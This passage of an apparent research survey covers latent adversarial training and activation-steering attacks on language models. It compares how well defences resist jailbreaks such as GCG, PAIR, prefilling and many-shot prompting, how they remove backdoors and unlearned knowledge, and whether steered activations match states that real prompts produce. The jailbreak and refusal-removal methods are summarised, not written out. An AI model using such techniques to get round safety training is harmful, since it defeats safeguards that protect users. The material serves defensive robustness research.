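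Fu and Wang (2026), in *Understanding and Improving Continuous Adversarial Training for LLMs via In-context Learning Theory*, prove a more complete result for attention without a softmax, trained on regression problems. Their upper bound on the error under attack falls as the embedding budget used in training rises. The bound also depends on how much the embedding matrix stretches each direction, and penalizing the spread of these stretch factors improved the trade-off between robustness and usefulness in real language models. The proof supports the general idea but doesn't cover LAT in later layers. It also assumes continuous input vectors, whereas a jailbreak replaces or adds whole tokens. An adversarial suffix adds new positions for the reply to attend to, which perturbing the original prompt doesn't do.

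Sheshadri and colleagues directly measured transfer to text attacks. On Llama-3-8B-Instruct, they compared refusal training alone with refusal training plus both LAT and training on perturbed embeddings. The attacks included PAIR, which uses another language model to rewrite the request, AutoPrompt, which searches for adversarial tokens as GCG does, and a many-shot attack, which fills the prompt with examples of compliance.

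| Attack | Original model | Refusal training | With embedding training and LAT |
|---|---|---|---|
| Direct request | 8.6% | 0.0% | 0.0% |
| PAIR | 8.9% | 14.3% | 3.3% |
| Prefilling | 48.8% | 13.5% | 6.8% |
| AutoPrompt | 15.1% | 1.0% | 0.0% |
| GCG | 19.7% | 3.9% | 0.9% |
| Many-shot with GCG | 16.5% | 3.3% | 0.0% |

The full recipe reduced the success rate of every attack, but refusal training alone accounts for about 84 per cent of the reduction for both prefilling and GCG. The clearest evidence for activation training comes from PAIR, because refusal training alone made the model more vulnerable to that attack.

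Sheshadri and colleagues tested embedding training with and without LAT only on Llama-2-7B-chat, where adding LAT gave the best average robustness. The activation attacks also took far less compute than attacks on text. The full recipe matched or beat R2D2, which trains against GCG suffixes, on all but one measure, with over 700 times fewer passes through the model. The exact attack success rates may be unreliable, because the researchers estimate that in some cases most of the attacks their automatic grader marked as successful may have failed.

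LAT's gains extended beyond jailbreaks to removing knowledge from models. After training in English to forget Harry Potter, a model's measured familiarity with the books when questioned in Spanish was 0.038 without LAT and 0.012 with it. LAT also made forgotten knowledge somewhat harder to restore. Across experiments on hazardous biology and cybersecurity, repeated training on two examples recovered 74.7 per cent of the lost performance without LAT and 59.9 per cent with it.

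### Harmless rewording

Fu and Barez tested whether activation training helps with ordinary paraphrases. They first took 100 requests to Llama-2-13b-chat, each with ten paraphrases, and measured the distances between their last-token activations after layer 20. The paraphrase that produced the worst answer was farther from the original than two paraphrases typically were from each other. But GPT-4 wrote all the paraphrases, which may make them resemble one another more than they resemble the original, so the typical distance from the original to a paraphrase would be a better baseline. Distance also correlated only modestly with loss of quality, at 0.36.

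The training method makes δ as long as possible while limiting how much the loss on the correct answer may change, whereas the usual approach limits the length of δ and searches for the greatest damage. The model then learns to give the correct answer with δ in place. Compared with ordinary fine-tuning, this raised the worst-case win rate, which scores each request by its least successful phrasing, by 0.5 to 4 percentage points. The gain is real but small, and its lower end is hard to distinguish from no gain on a benchmark of 100 requests.

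### Embedding training or latent training

The embedding is the continuous site closest to the text, so it is the natural alternative to LAT in later layers. Casper and colleagues usually found a better trade-off between ordinary and robust performance by perturbing a later layer. The advantage was large for images but small for a text classifier. Against human-written attacks, LAT improved the area under the trade-off curve by only 1.1 per cent more than embedding training did.

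The results for Llama-2-7B-chat depended on the dataset. On BeaverTails, a collection of harmless and harmful replies, LAT was better at making the model forget harmful text, but embedding training was better at removing trojans. On the Anthropic dataset, LAT was better at removing the same trojans. Each method made a trojan harder to remove in some configurations. The experiments didn't include jailbreaks, so they don't show which site protects better against them.

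Targeted LAT did better against backdoors in Sheshadri and colleagues' study. Without knowing the trigger, they trained five backdoored models to prefer harmless replies while perturbations pushed the models towards harmful ones. For one backdoor, a score for how safe the triggered replies were rose from −6.95 to −1.27 with ordinary preference training and to 2.78 with LAT. These perturbations were chosen using a general idea of the bad behaviour, whereas Casper's were untargeted.

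Abbas and colleagues tested whether either kind of training keeps a model refusing harmful requests after its own refusal direction is removed. The model with embedding training still refused 38.1 per cent of them, compared with 20.4 per cent for the original model and 16.9 per cent for the model trained at layer 4 (LAT). The researchers conclude that LAT made the model more vulnerable than the original, but the confidence intervals for those two overlap, so the evidence for this is much weaker than the evidence that embedding training helps.

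They attribute the weakness of the LAT model to a more concentrated representation of refusal. Two directions accounted for about 74 per cent of the variation in its activation differences, compared with 54 per cent in the original model. This explanation is doubtful because most of the increase came from the second direction, and the attack removed only one direction. The result still shows that training against added vectors at one layer does not necessarily protect against removing a direction at all layers.

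### Training against the Activation Steering Attack

Gu and colleagues tried to fix the weaknesses they had found with their Activation Steering Attack. They collected 4,862 cases in which a random vector at a particular layer had turned a safe reply into an unsafe one, and used 60 per cent of them for training. For each training example, they injected a new random vector at the layer where the attack had succeeded and trained the model to give its original safe reply. After 20 training steps, they averaged the new weights with the old ones to limit the loss of general ability.

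The success rate at the most vulnerable layer fell in all six models. It dropped from 60 to 28 per cent in Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct and from 36 to 13 per cent in Qwen-2.5-7B-Instruct, but only from 35 to 30 per cent in Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct. Vulnerability also fell at layers other than those used in training. This is plausible because the skip connection carries an injected vector into every later layer, so training can make those layers more resistant to it. But the training examples came from several layers, so the experiment doesn't show how far protection would spread if they came from only one.

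After training, the most vulnerable layer moved in every model, for example from layer 14 to layer 19 in Qwen-2.5-7B-Instruct. Gu and colleagues compare this to "whack-a-mole". Part of the movement may be chance, since the attack's success rate varies a lot with the random vector and is often similar across several layers. Even so, a defender should retest all layers after training. The evaluation used activation attacks and ordinary questions, so it doesn't establish whether this kind of training helps against jailbreaks.

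### LAT against newer defences

Hu, Dornbusch and colleagues (2026) argue in *Closing the Distribution Gap in Adversarial Training for LLMs* that a better search for δ can't fix the main weakness of these methods. PGD explores the neighbourhood of each training prompt, but a request in the past tense or in another language may lie outside all those neighbourhoods. Their method, DAT, uses a diffusion language model to generate prompts likely to precede a given harmful reply, and then perturbs the embeddings of those prompts. They prove that the error under attack on the generated prompts is close to the error under attack on real prompts if the two distributions closely match, so the guarantee weakens as the match gets worse.

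Chen and colleagues compared DAT with targeted LAT, their own target-free method, and two methods that use no PGD, ReFAT and Deep-Refusal. ReFAT trains a model while removing a refusal direction, and Deep-Refusal removes such directions at random layers and positions. The table shows each method's average harmfulness score over seven text attacks, where lower is better. The percentages in brackets are the shares of harmless but suspicious-looking requests that the model refused.

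| Training | Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct | Llama-3-8B-Instruct | Mistral-7B-Instruct |
|---|---|---|---|
| None added | 29.4 (5.6%) | 15.7 (10.0%) | 50.8 (1.2%) |
| Targeted LAT | 10.2 (21.5%) | 6.6 (38.4%) | 12.7 (4.7%) |
| ReFAT | 8.9 (16.7%) | 7.2 (29.9%) | 12.1 (3.6%) |
| Deep-Refusal | 9.0 (18.1%) | 6.7 (32.3%) | 11.9 (3.9%) |
| DAT | 8.7 (15.4%) | 6.3 (27.4%) | 10.9 (3.3%) |
| Target-free | 4.1 (12.5%) | 4.2 (19.5%) | 5.3 (4.2%) |

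Targeted LAT still protects substantially, but it is no longer the most effective method, and it causes the most needless refusals in all three models. ReFAT and Deep-Refusal perform about as well without searching for a worst-case δ, so a stronger activation attack is evidently not always more useful for training.

Targeted LAT barely helped against CodeChameleon, which disguises a request as an encrypted coding task. It reduced the score on Llama-3-8B-Instruct only from 22.3 to 19.2, while the target-free method reduced it to 8.3. This attack accounts for about two-thirds of the target-free method's advantage over targeted LAT on that model. LAT handled translation better than Hu and colleagues' argument might suggest, reducing the score from 10.0 to 4.2.

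*Sparse Autoencoders are Capable LLM Jailbreak Mitigators* reports more favourable results for LAT. Against thirteen jailbreaks, LAT reached higher peak safety than the paper's own steering defence on three of four models. On Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct the two were about equally safe, but steering preserved much more of the model's general ability. An operator can also adjust steering while the model runs, whereas changing the balance between safety and general ability in a LAT model requires retraining. LAT had about twice as much training data in this comparison.

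Chen and colleagues attribute their improvement to the variety of the perturbations. In a test on Qwen, training with the 64 most dissimilar of their 512 vectors protected the model as well as training with all 512, and both did better than training with a single targeted vector. This shows that 64 dissimilar vectors are enough, but not that variety was the reason, because the test didn't compare them with 64 similar or randomly chosen vectors.

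## How closely perturbed states resemble those produced by real text

How closely perturbed states resemble those produced by real text matters mainly to developers who use activation attacks to prepare a model for hostile text or to predict its behavior on such text. The evidence on this resemblance comes from steering vectors, activation swaps and trained interventions, not from PGD attacks on safety training.

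### What a changed prompt does

Suppose a user puts a ten-token instruction before a 64-token prompt. The original tokens keep their embeddings, but they can now attend to the instruction, so all 64 residual streams change from the first attention block onwards. Every later layer adds to the change, because the tokens attend to the instruction again and to one another's altered keys and values.

When a change in the text alters the key at a position, it normally alters the value too, because the model computes both from the same residual stream.

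The injection sites and position sets depart from this pattern in different ways.

| Injection | Difference from a change of text |
|---|---|
| Residual stream, one layer, all prompt positions | The layers below keep their old states |
| Residual stream, final prompt position only | The positions that hold the request keep their old states |
| Attention output, one layer | Context does enter the stream here, but normally in many layers |
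| MLP output | The output changes although the MLP's input has not |
| Cached key without its value | The two no longer come from one state |
| Cache computed by the same model from the same text | None |

The mismatch is most severe when only the final prompt position changes. Because of the causal mask, the state at position 64 depends only on the first 64 tokens. If positions 1 to 63 stay the same, only a different token at position 64 can change the state there, so a vocabulary of 128,000 tokens allows at most 128,000 states at that position in a given layer. In a chat, the template also fixes the last token, which leaves one possible state. Any δ confined to that position, however small, therefore creates a combination of states that no chat produces. Perturbing every prompt position avoids this problem except at the first token, whose state never depends on the request.

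Adding δ to an MLP's output gives the same results as adding δ to the residual stream at the layer's exit. So although an MLP's output can't change in an ordinary run unless its input does, this is no reason to perturb the residual stream instead.

It is less clear whether real text could change a cached key without changing its value. Llama-3.1-8B computes 1,024 entries each for keys and values per layer from a stream of 4,096, so some change to the stream could alter the keys and leave all the values the same, within the limits that the norm imposes. Llama-2-7B computes 4,096 of each, so a change to the stream will generally alter both. Even where a suitable stream exists, text may never produce it.

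Grant, Han and colleagues (2025) prove a general version of this problem in *Addressing divergent representations from causal interventions on neural networks*. For example, if the natural states fill a disc of radius 1 centred on the origin, then (1, 0) and (0, 1) are both natural. Combining the first coordinate of one with the second coordinate of the other gives (1, 1), which is outside the disc, 1.41 from the centre. Unless the natural set is a box aligned with the axes, mixing coordinates eventually produces a state outside it. Pairing a key from one text with a value from another is this kind of mixing.

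A cache computed from real text is reachable by definition if the model, the preceding text and the positions match. Pustovit's test, in which supplying facts as a cache never changed whether an answer was right, is consistent with this. Other cache experiments relax one of the conditions. *HijackKV* reuses vectors from real text after a different beginning, Ganesh and colleagues combined the histories of two conversations, and Loos and Eberle supplied states from a different model.

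### The proof that steered states have no exact prompt

Mishra, Khashabi and Liu (2026), in *Steered LLM Activations are Non-Surjective*, proved that steering almost surely produces states that no prompt produces exactly. They consider a vector v added at every token position in one layer, and treat three cases:

- If v is random, the probability that a steered state equals any prompt's state at any position is zero.
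- The same holds if v is a difference of average activations, with at least two prompts on each side.
- If someone chooses v to force a match at one position, the states almost surely differ at the next.

Mishra and colleagues treat the squared distance between a steered state of one prompt and a natural state of another as a function g of the model's weights. With smooth activation functions such as GELU, g is real-analytic, meaning that a power series describes it around every point. Such a function is either zero everywhere or zero only on a set of no volume. To rule out the first possibility, they construct, for each case, one setting of the weights at which g is positive. With weights drawn at random, the two states therefore match exactly with probability zero. Because there are only countably many pairs of prompts, this holds for all pairs at once.

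To cover trained weights, which are not random draws, Mishra and colleagues rely on *Language Models are Injective and Hence Invertible* (2025). That paper proves that different prompts almost surely give different internal states and that this remains true after a finite number of gradient-descent steps.

For averaged vectors, they also assume that the prompts on each side vary in length and don't all have the same token at any position. They consider this true of any practical set of prompts, but chat prompts usually begin and end with the same template tokens. The result probably still holds, because a token that appears at the same position on both sides cancels out of the difference.

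The theorems don't cover PGD with a separate δ at each position. With no limit on the size of δ, an attacker could set each one to the difference between two prompts' residual streams at that position and exactly reproduce the second prompt's states in that layer. Almost every other choice of δ would produce states that match no real prompt's, simply because prompts are countable and the possible values of δ are not.

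### How much follows from counting

Prompts up to a given length produce only a finite number of states, which occupy no volume in a space of 4,096 dimensions. Adding a vector drawn from a continuous distribution, even one a billionth of the stream's length, therefore produces a state that matches none of them, with probability one. Rounding errors also move states off these points. Mishra and colleagues had to accept near matches in their tests because processing prompts in batches changed the activations slightly in this way.

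Exact unreachability therefore can't distinguish a drastic perturbation from a negligible one. It also assumes real numbers with unlimited precision. At 16 bits per entry, a stream with 4,096 entries has 2^65,536 possible values. A token from a vocabulary of 128,000 carries about 17 bits, so beyond about 3,900 tokens there are more possible prompts than possible values, and some prompts must share a state. Counting therefore no longer rules out that steered states are among the shared ones, though it doesn't show that they are. Mishra and colleagues acknowledge that their theory leaves out such effects, but they found similar results when they repeated the tests on a 4-bit version of Llama.

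The conclusion reverses if the input can vary continuously. Jiang and Haghtalab (2025), in *On Surjectivity of Neural Networks*, proved that some choice of input embeddings produces any given set of output vectors in a pre-norm transformer. A pre-norm block computes x + f(Norm(x)). The normalised input has limited length, so f(Norm(x)) can't be longer than some M. To reach a target y, consider the map

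F(x) = y − f(Norm(x))

The map x ↦ y − f(Norm(x)) sends every point to within ‖y‖ + M of the origin, so it sends a large enough ball into itself. By Brouwer's theorem, a continuous map from a ball into itself has a fixed point x*. Then x* = y − f(Norm(x*)), so x* + f(Norm(x*)) = y. Applying the argument block by block extends the result to the whole network.

An attack on the word embeddings with no size limit could therefore reproduce any attack on the residual stream, at any layer. Jiang and Haghtalab state that the theorem doesn't apply directly to attacks made of discrete tokens. The two results are compatible because they differ only in the inputs they allow.

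### Searching for a matching prompt

Mishra and colleagues tested their conclusion on three chat models of about 1 billion parameters or fewer, one each from the Llama 3.2, Qwen 2.5 and Gemma 3 families. They used one vector that suppresses refusals and another that gives the model a malicious persona, with ten prompts for each.

The first test used SipIt, an algorithm from *Language Models are Injective and Hence Invertible* that recovers a prompt from its activations. It tries every token in the vocabulary at the first position, keeps the one whose activation matches, and moves on to the next. SipIt recovered the prompts from natural activations in all three models, but it failed at the first token every time with steered activations.

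Failure at the first position was almost inevitable because the state there depends on only one token. Each token in the vocabulary therefore gives only one possible state, and the steering had moved the activation away from all of them. A much smaller perturbation would also have failed to match if it exceeded the matching tolerance.

When the algorithm had to choose the nearest token at each position, it usually recovered the original prompt, even under strong steering. Mishra and colleagues interpret this as a sign that steering causes unnatural shifts that no other prompt could produce. However, geometry would give the same result in most cases. If two tokens' states are a distance D apart and the steering vector has length s and is perpendicular to the difference between them, the steered state is s from the original token's state and √(s² + D²) from the other, so the original stays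 nearest however large s becomes.

A second test of whether longer prompts could produce steered states put up to 64 examples of compliance before a harmful request and compared the resulting activations with those from steering. In Llama, adding examples overcame more refusals but moved the activations further from the steered ones, so the two attacks probably work differently. But 64 examples also change the activations in many ways unrelated to refusal, and the total distance includes all of those changes. Measuring the change along the refusal direction would have been more informative.

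The two kinds of attack differ more visibly in their effect on a model's behaviour. Forcing the reply to begin with the word "Here" overcame refusals in Llama-3-8B-Instruct on 92.8 per cent of 572 harmful requests, and steering on 99.0 per cent. In a version trained with LAT, the rates were 0 and 91.0 per cent. The test counts any reply without a stock refusal phrase as a success, so it probably overstates all of these rates, but this is unlikely to account for the 91-point gap in the LAT-trained version.

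A model can therefore resist a text attack and still fail badly under steering. Activation attacks can still help predict vulnerability to text attacks. In a study of unlearning, Che and colleagues found that models more vulnerable to activation attacks also tended to be more vulnerable to text attacks. Such prediction requires only that the two vulnerabilities correlate across models.

### Close to a real state, but by the wrong route

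If exact matching is too strict, an alternative is to measure how far a perturbed state is from the nearest reachable state. Later layers compute continuous functions, so a state close enough to a reachable one will give nearly the same output. Mishra and colleagues leave the question of distance to future work.

Distance also has a weakness as a measure, because a small perturbation can do more harm than a large one, depending on its direction. Grant, Han and colleagues call a departure from natural states harmless if it doesn't affect later computation, as when a matrix W gives W(h + δ) = Wh. They call it pernicious if it activates a pathway that is inactive on natural inputs.

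Liu and Chen (2026), in *Right Answer, Wrong Mechanism*, planted dormant pathways in four models of up to 7 billion parameters to test whether distance can be used to tell the two apart. The added units stayed inactive on every test prompt and fired only when an intervention pushed later activations beyond their natural range. They then switched the units off to see which interventions depended on them. The tasks were to choose between singular and plural verbs and between "he" and "she".

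Among interventions that gave the intended answer, distance to the nearest natural state was a poor guide to which ones had used a planted pathway. On a scale where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect, it scored 0.21 to 0.46 on the pronoun task and at most 0.62 across both tasks. In the pronoun task, the interventions that worked for the wrong reason tended to be closer to natural states than the others.

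Trained interventions also ended up using these pathways. One method uses gradient descent to find the direction along which swapping activations between two runs changes the answer. On the pronoun task, 81 to 100 per cent of its successes depended mainly on the planted units when the model contained the more detectable kinds of pathway. PGD would presumably use such a pathway too, since it also follows gradients and has more freedom because it can fit a new δ to every prompt.

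It is less certain whether ordinary models have many such pathways. In unmodified GPT-2 and Pythia models, at most 0.8 per cent of successful interventions depended on later neurons leaving their natural range. In Qwen2.5-7B, the share was about 30 per cent in one test on verbs, in which Liu and Chen prevented the search from using the directions that normally carry the answer.

### Steering at natural scale

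Another way to judge realism is to measure how far real text moves the activation and test whether a perturbation of that size still works. Shih, Winnicki and Darve (2026) did this in *When Does Activation Steering Change What a Model Computes From?* with the function vectors described earlier, which they built from attention heads' outputs. One vector made a Qwen model put verbs into the past tense, and the other made a Llama model translate English into Spanish.

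For each of 64 new queries per model, they wrote two prompts, one with correct examples of the task and one with the same words but the answers shuffled. They then ran the shuffled prompt and changed the model's states only at the final prompt position. The table gives the resulting gain in the correct answer's log-probability relative to an alternative answer's, as a share of the gain from copying in the states from the prompt with correct examples at the chosen layer and every later one.

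| Change at the final prompt position | Qwen | Llama |
|---|---|---|
| Real states, chosen layer and all later layers | 100% | 100% |
| Real state, chosen layer only | 1.4% | −1.5% |
| Steering vector, usual size | 54.4% | 82.4% |
| Steering vector, natural size | 0.7% | 1.7% |

The effective vectors were 77 and 26 times as long as the typical difference between the two prompts' states. At that typical length, they had almost no effect. This kind of steering therefore doesn't work by recreating the state the correct prompt would have produced at that position.

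The reference case was bound to succeed, because copying the last layer's state copies the prediction itself. The single-layer patch had little chance because it changed only the final position, at layer 7 or 8, and that position went on attending to the shuffled examples in later layers. If Shih and colleagues had copied the correct prompt's streams at every position after that layer, all later layers would have computed exactly what they compute for the correct prompt. The result is therefore evidence against changing the final position alone, but not against changing a single layer at every position.

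The factors of 77 and 26 also apply to one task and one layer per model, which the researchers chose because steering worked well there. The calibration multiplied the vectors by 15 and 10. If the reported lengths include those multipliers, the original vectors were about 5 and 2.6 times the natural change.

A plain difference of averages tends to err the opposite way. *Understanding Unreliability of Steering Vectors in Language Models* explains that individual differences partly cancel when they point in different directions, so the vector, before any scaling, can be shorter than most of the natural changes it summarises.

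The effect was more specific to the chosen direction in Llama than in Qwen. In Llama, four other directions of the same length had little or no useful effect. In Qwen, three directions derived from real activations worked slightly better than the steering vector, with effects of 61 to 67 per cent, and a random direction had an effect of 17.5 per cent.

Shih and colleagues also subtracted the vector a few layers after adding it. Early subtraction removed the task-specific effect, so the model still depended on the vector and had not turned it into a lasting state of its own.

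An edit built from natural states can work at one position when the model keeps the relevant information there. In another experiment, Shih and colleagues trained a 7-billion-parameter model to follow a sequence of moves and write down the state after each one. One bit of that state depended on the order of the moves. They changed this bit in the residual stream at one written token by adding the difference between average states within a 16-dimensional subspace, without changing the visible text. The model then applied the next move to the edited state in 80 per cent of cases under one set of rules and 91 per cent under another, compared with about 2 per cent for random edits. When they changed the next move, the answer changed to match, so the edit had not just forced a particular output.

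### One steered token in place of a prompt token

Zhu and Zhu's study of Prefix Steering finds that, under certain conditions, changing one existing token has exactly the same effect on an attention head as adding a new token to the prompt. The study presents this as a reply to the view that steering and prompting are fundamentally different.

Let a later token with query q give the existing token t an attention weight of aₜ before the softmax normalises it, and suppose that the added token p would get aₚ. To replace both, the steered token needs a weight of aₜ + aₚ and a value of

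(aₜvₜ + aₚvₚ) / (aₜ + aₚ)

If aₜ is 1 and aₚ is 3, it needs a weight of 4 and a value made of one quarter vₜ and three quarters vₚ. One change to the stream that achieves this is

r = w(hₚ − hₜ) + cz, where w = aₚ / (aₜ + aₚ)

The first term gives the correct value. The value matrix maps the vector z to zero, so adding z changes the key but not the value, and c sets how far the weight rises. The match is possible as long as some such z changes the score for q.

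This is consistent with the proof that steered states have no exact prompt. Probably no text produces the steered token's state, and r may even change the key independently of the value, but the head's output is exactly what a real prompt would have given. If the aim is to imitate the effect of text on the reply, the states of later tokens matter more than the state at the injection point.

The theorem covers one head in one layer, with every other state fixed. Heads that share a cached value would generally each need a different value. The vector r also depends on the query, but it still works if the query changes in a direction that doesn't affect the relevant scores. With keys of 128 entries, the query can change in at least 126 dimensions without affecting those scores. The possible error grows in proportion to how far the query moves outside those dimensions.

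Zhu and Zhu tested this in the attention computation of OLMo 3 7B, including the normalisation and position encoding that the theorem omits. The error was very small where the theory predicted a match and grew with distance from there. It also tended to grow with the number of prompt tokens to imitate and the number of tokens steered. A one-token match is therefore weak evidence that steering could imitate a long jailbreak, and Zhu and Zhu do not claim that the match extends to a full model.

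### Copying a prompt token by token

Instead of proving that a match exists, researchers can measure what a prompt does and train a perturbation to copy it. In *Steer Like the LLM*, Heyman and Vandeputte (2026) have a model write a reply to a prompt that contains an instruction. They then run the same reply after the prompt without the instruction and subtract the activations:

Δᵢ = activation at reply token i with the instruction − activation at token i without it

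Because the reply is identical in both runs, Δᵢ isolates the instruction's effect at each token, including everything accumulated since the first layer. Heyman and Vandeputte also define a version that isolates what a single layer adds, by feeding that layer the same input in both runs: the previous layer's activations from the run with the instruction.

The size of Δᵢ varies sharply from token to token, so a constant vector can't match it even if its direction is right. The replacement adds a fixed direction scaled by ReLU(w·A + b), where A is the current activation, w and b are learned, and ReLU turns negative numbers into zero. One version steers a single layer, and another steers all of them. The most direct form of training minimises the gap between the steered activations and those the instruction produced.

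Matching the activations that real text produces beat existing steering methods on three benchmarks and did well against prompting on two of them. But closer resemblance doesn't always improve control. For behaviours that don't fit a single direction, it can help to train on the probability of the reply instead of matching activations.

The same subtraction would work on a successful jailbreak. The resulting Δᵢ would give the size of the change that a real prompt causes at each position and layer, which would be a much better basis for choosing ε than a value taken from another paper.

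### Activation plateaus

How close a perturbed state must be to a natural one also depends on how much of the disturbance the later layers absorb. If a researcher gradually moves an early activation away from its natural value, the activations in the last layers barely change at first and then change rapidly. The initial range where they barely change is called an activation plateau.

*Evaluating Synthetic Activations composed of SAE Latents in GPT-2* (Giglemiani, Petrova and colleagues, 2024) used this behaviour to test whether artificial activations resemble real ones. The artificial activations were built with a sparse autoencoder, which breaks an activation into a few directions from a large learned dictionary. A simple version replaced each direction with one that is active about as often. A structured version also preserved each direction's similarity to the strongest one.

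In the first experiment, they moved real activations towards various targets in steps of length 0.5 and recorded where the last layer changed fastest.

| Target | Average step of fastest change |
|---|---|
| Real activation | 41.1 |
| Structured synthetic | 43.5 |
| Simple synthetic | 49.6 |
| Random, with natural mean and covariance | 52.5 |

The structured activations came close to real ones. In a second experiment, Giglemiani and colleagues started from each kind of activation and moved towards random points. Real activations had more pronounced plateaus than synthetic ones. An artificial state can therefore resemble a real one as the endpoint of a perturbation but be less stable as the starting point.

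The first experiment is also harder to interpret than it seems, because moving towards a target subtracts the original activation as well as adding the new one. Lee and Heimersheim (2024), in *Investigating Sensitive Directions in GPT-2*, show that this subtraction causes much of the disturbance. When they used the difference between two unrelated activations instead, real and random activations had almost the same effect. This problem affects the plateau experiment less, because it mainly compares starting points.

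In *Evidence for feature-specific error correction in LLMs*, Ferreira da Silva and Heimersheim (2026) also found plateaus in six models, including newer ones such as Gemma-2-9B and Llama-3.1-8B. They rotated the activation at layer 2 towards a chosen direction and measured the resulting change in the second-to-last layer. Directions for single concepts, such as gender or wealth, ended the plateau sooner than mixtures of two such directions.

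To measure this, they fitted an exponent p to the boundary of the plateau. A mixture works as well as a pure direction when p is 2, and has to go further when p is higher. They found a p of about 2.3 for concept directions and about 2 for random ones. The preference for pure concept directions is consistent across models but slight. For two equally sensitive directions, an exponent of 2.3 means that the sine of the angle has to be only about 5 per cent larger for an even mixture.

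An attack has to overcome this stability to change what the model does. In the GPT-2 experiment, the fastest change came after the activation had moved about 21 to 26, and the typical activation norm was 56. The random vectors in the Activation Steering Attack were as long as the activation. The comparison is loose because the models and layers differ, but a vector that long is unlikely to leave the activation on a plateau.

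A researcher could use plateaus to check a successful δ by adding a little noise to the perturbed state and seeing whether the later layers dampen it as they do around real activations. If they don't, the perturbed state is probably outside the region that real text occupies. Passing the check would be weaker evidence that the state is inside that region, because some synthetic states may be stable too.

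### Clipping and normalisation

Clipping and normalisation take little compute and help keep perturbed states realistic, but they constrain the search much less than they appear to. Casper and colleagues clip perturbed activations to the minimum and maximum "across all neurons in the current batch". If this means one range for all neurons, a few very large activations could make it so wide that it hardly restricts the rest.

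A separate range for each neuron would be stricter, but it still defines a box that natural activations don't fill. Suppose each of 4,096 entries typically has size 1 and ranges from −4 to 4. A natural activation then has a length of about 64, but a corner of the box has a length of 256. Clipping also allows every mixture of natural entries, including those that Grant, Han and colleagues prove are outside the natural set.

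Liu and Chen tested this weakness. In one kind of planted pathway, the signal passed through 128 existing neurons, each of which stayed within its natural range. Only their combination was unnatural, and it could still determine the answer. Their detector holds every later neuron within its natural range and measures how much of the decision disappears. It worked well on the other pathways, but on these it scored only 0.39 to 0.70 in the three larger models. When Liu and Chen first moved the activations towards combinations seen in similar natural runs, the score rose to between 0.73 and 0.85 in most cases, but it remained at chance for Qwen2.5-7B on the pronoun task.

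Unlike a box, the rescaled budget that Sheshadri and colleagues tried reflects how much activations vary in each direction. It is more realistic in that respect, but a similar distance measure gave inconsistent results in Liu and Chen's tests.

Normalisation controls the length of the stream instead. A δ at right angles to h gives a stream of length √(‖h‖² + ‖δ‖²). If δ is a tenth as long as h, the stream grows by only 0.5 per cent, but if they are equally long, it grows by 41 per cent. Ferreira da Silva and Heimersheim avoid this growth by rotating the activation:

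h(α) = cos α · h + sin α · ‖h‖ · u

where u has length one and is at right angles to h. This is useful in an experiment because it separates direction from size. It doesn't ensure that the new direction is natural, since a rotation of 90 degrees towards a random u also preserves the norm.

Keeping the norm fixed doesn't always produce the most fluent text either. *A Geometric Account of Activation Steering through Angle-Norm Decomposition* (2026) compares six steering methods and finds that, when steering is strong, letting the norm grow modestly can reduce perplexity by a factor of up to 1.8 with little change in the intended effect. This is evidence against treating the original norm as the correct one, although lower perplexity shows that the output is more fluent, not that the internal state is more natural.

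Following the shape of the natural activations is more promising. *Manifold Steering Reveals the Shared Geometry of Neural Network Representation and Behavior* (2026) moves activations along the curved surface where natural ones lie, instead of in a straight line. This made the outputs more like those the model produces without intervention. The method needs a good estimate of that surface, which is much harder to get for arbitrary requests than for a narrow set of related concepts.

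A search can also penalise unnatural activity in later layers instead of restricting δ. When Liu and Chen added such a penalty to their trained interventions in GPT-2, the share of successes that depended mainly on planted pathways fell from nearly all to under 5 per cent. These false successes remained, however, when they blocked the search from using the normal route to the answer. PGD could include the same penalty in its loss, but this would weaken the attack.
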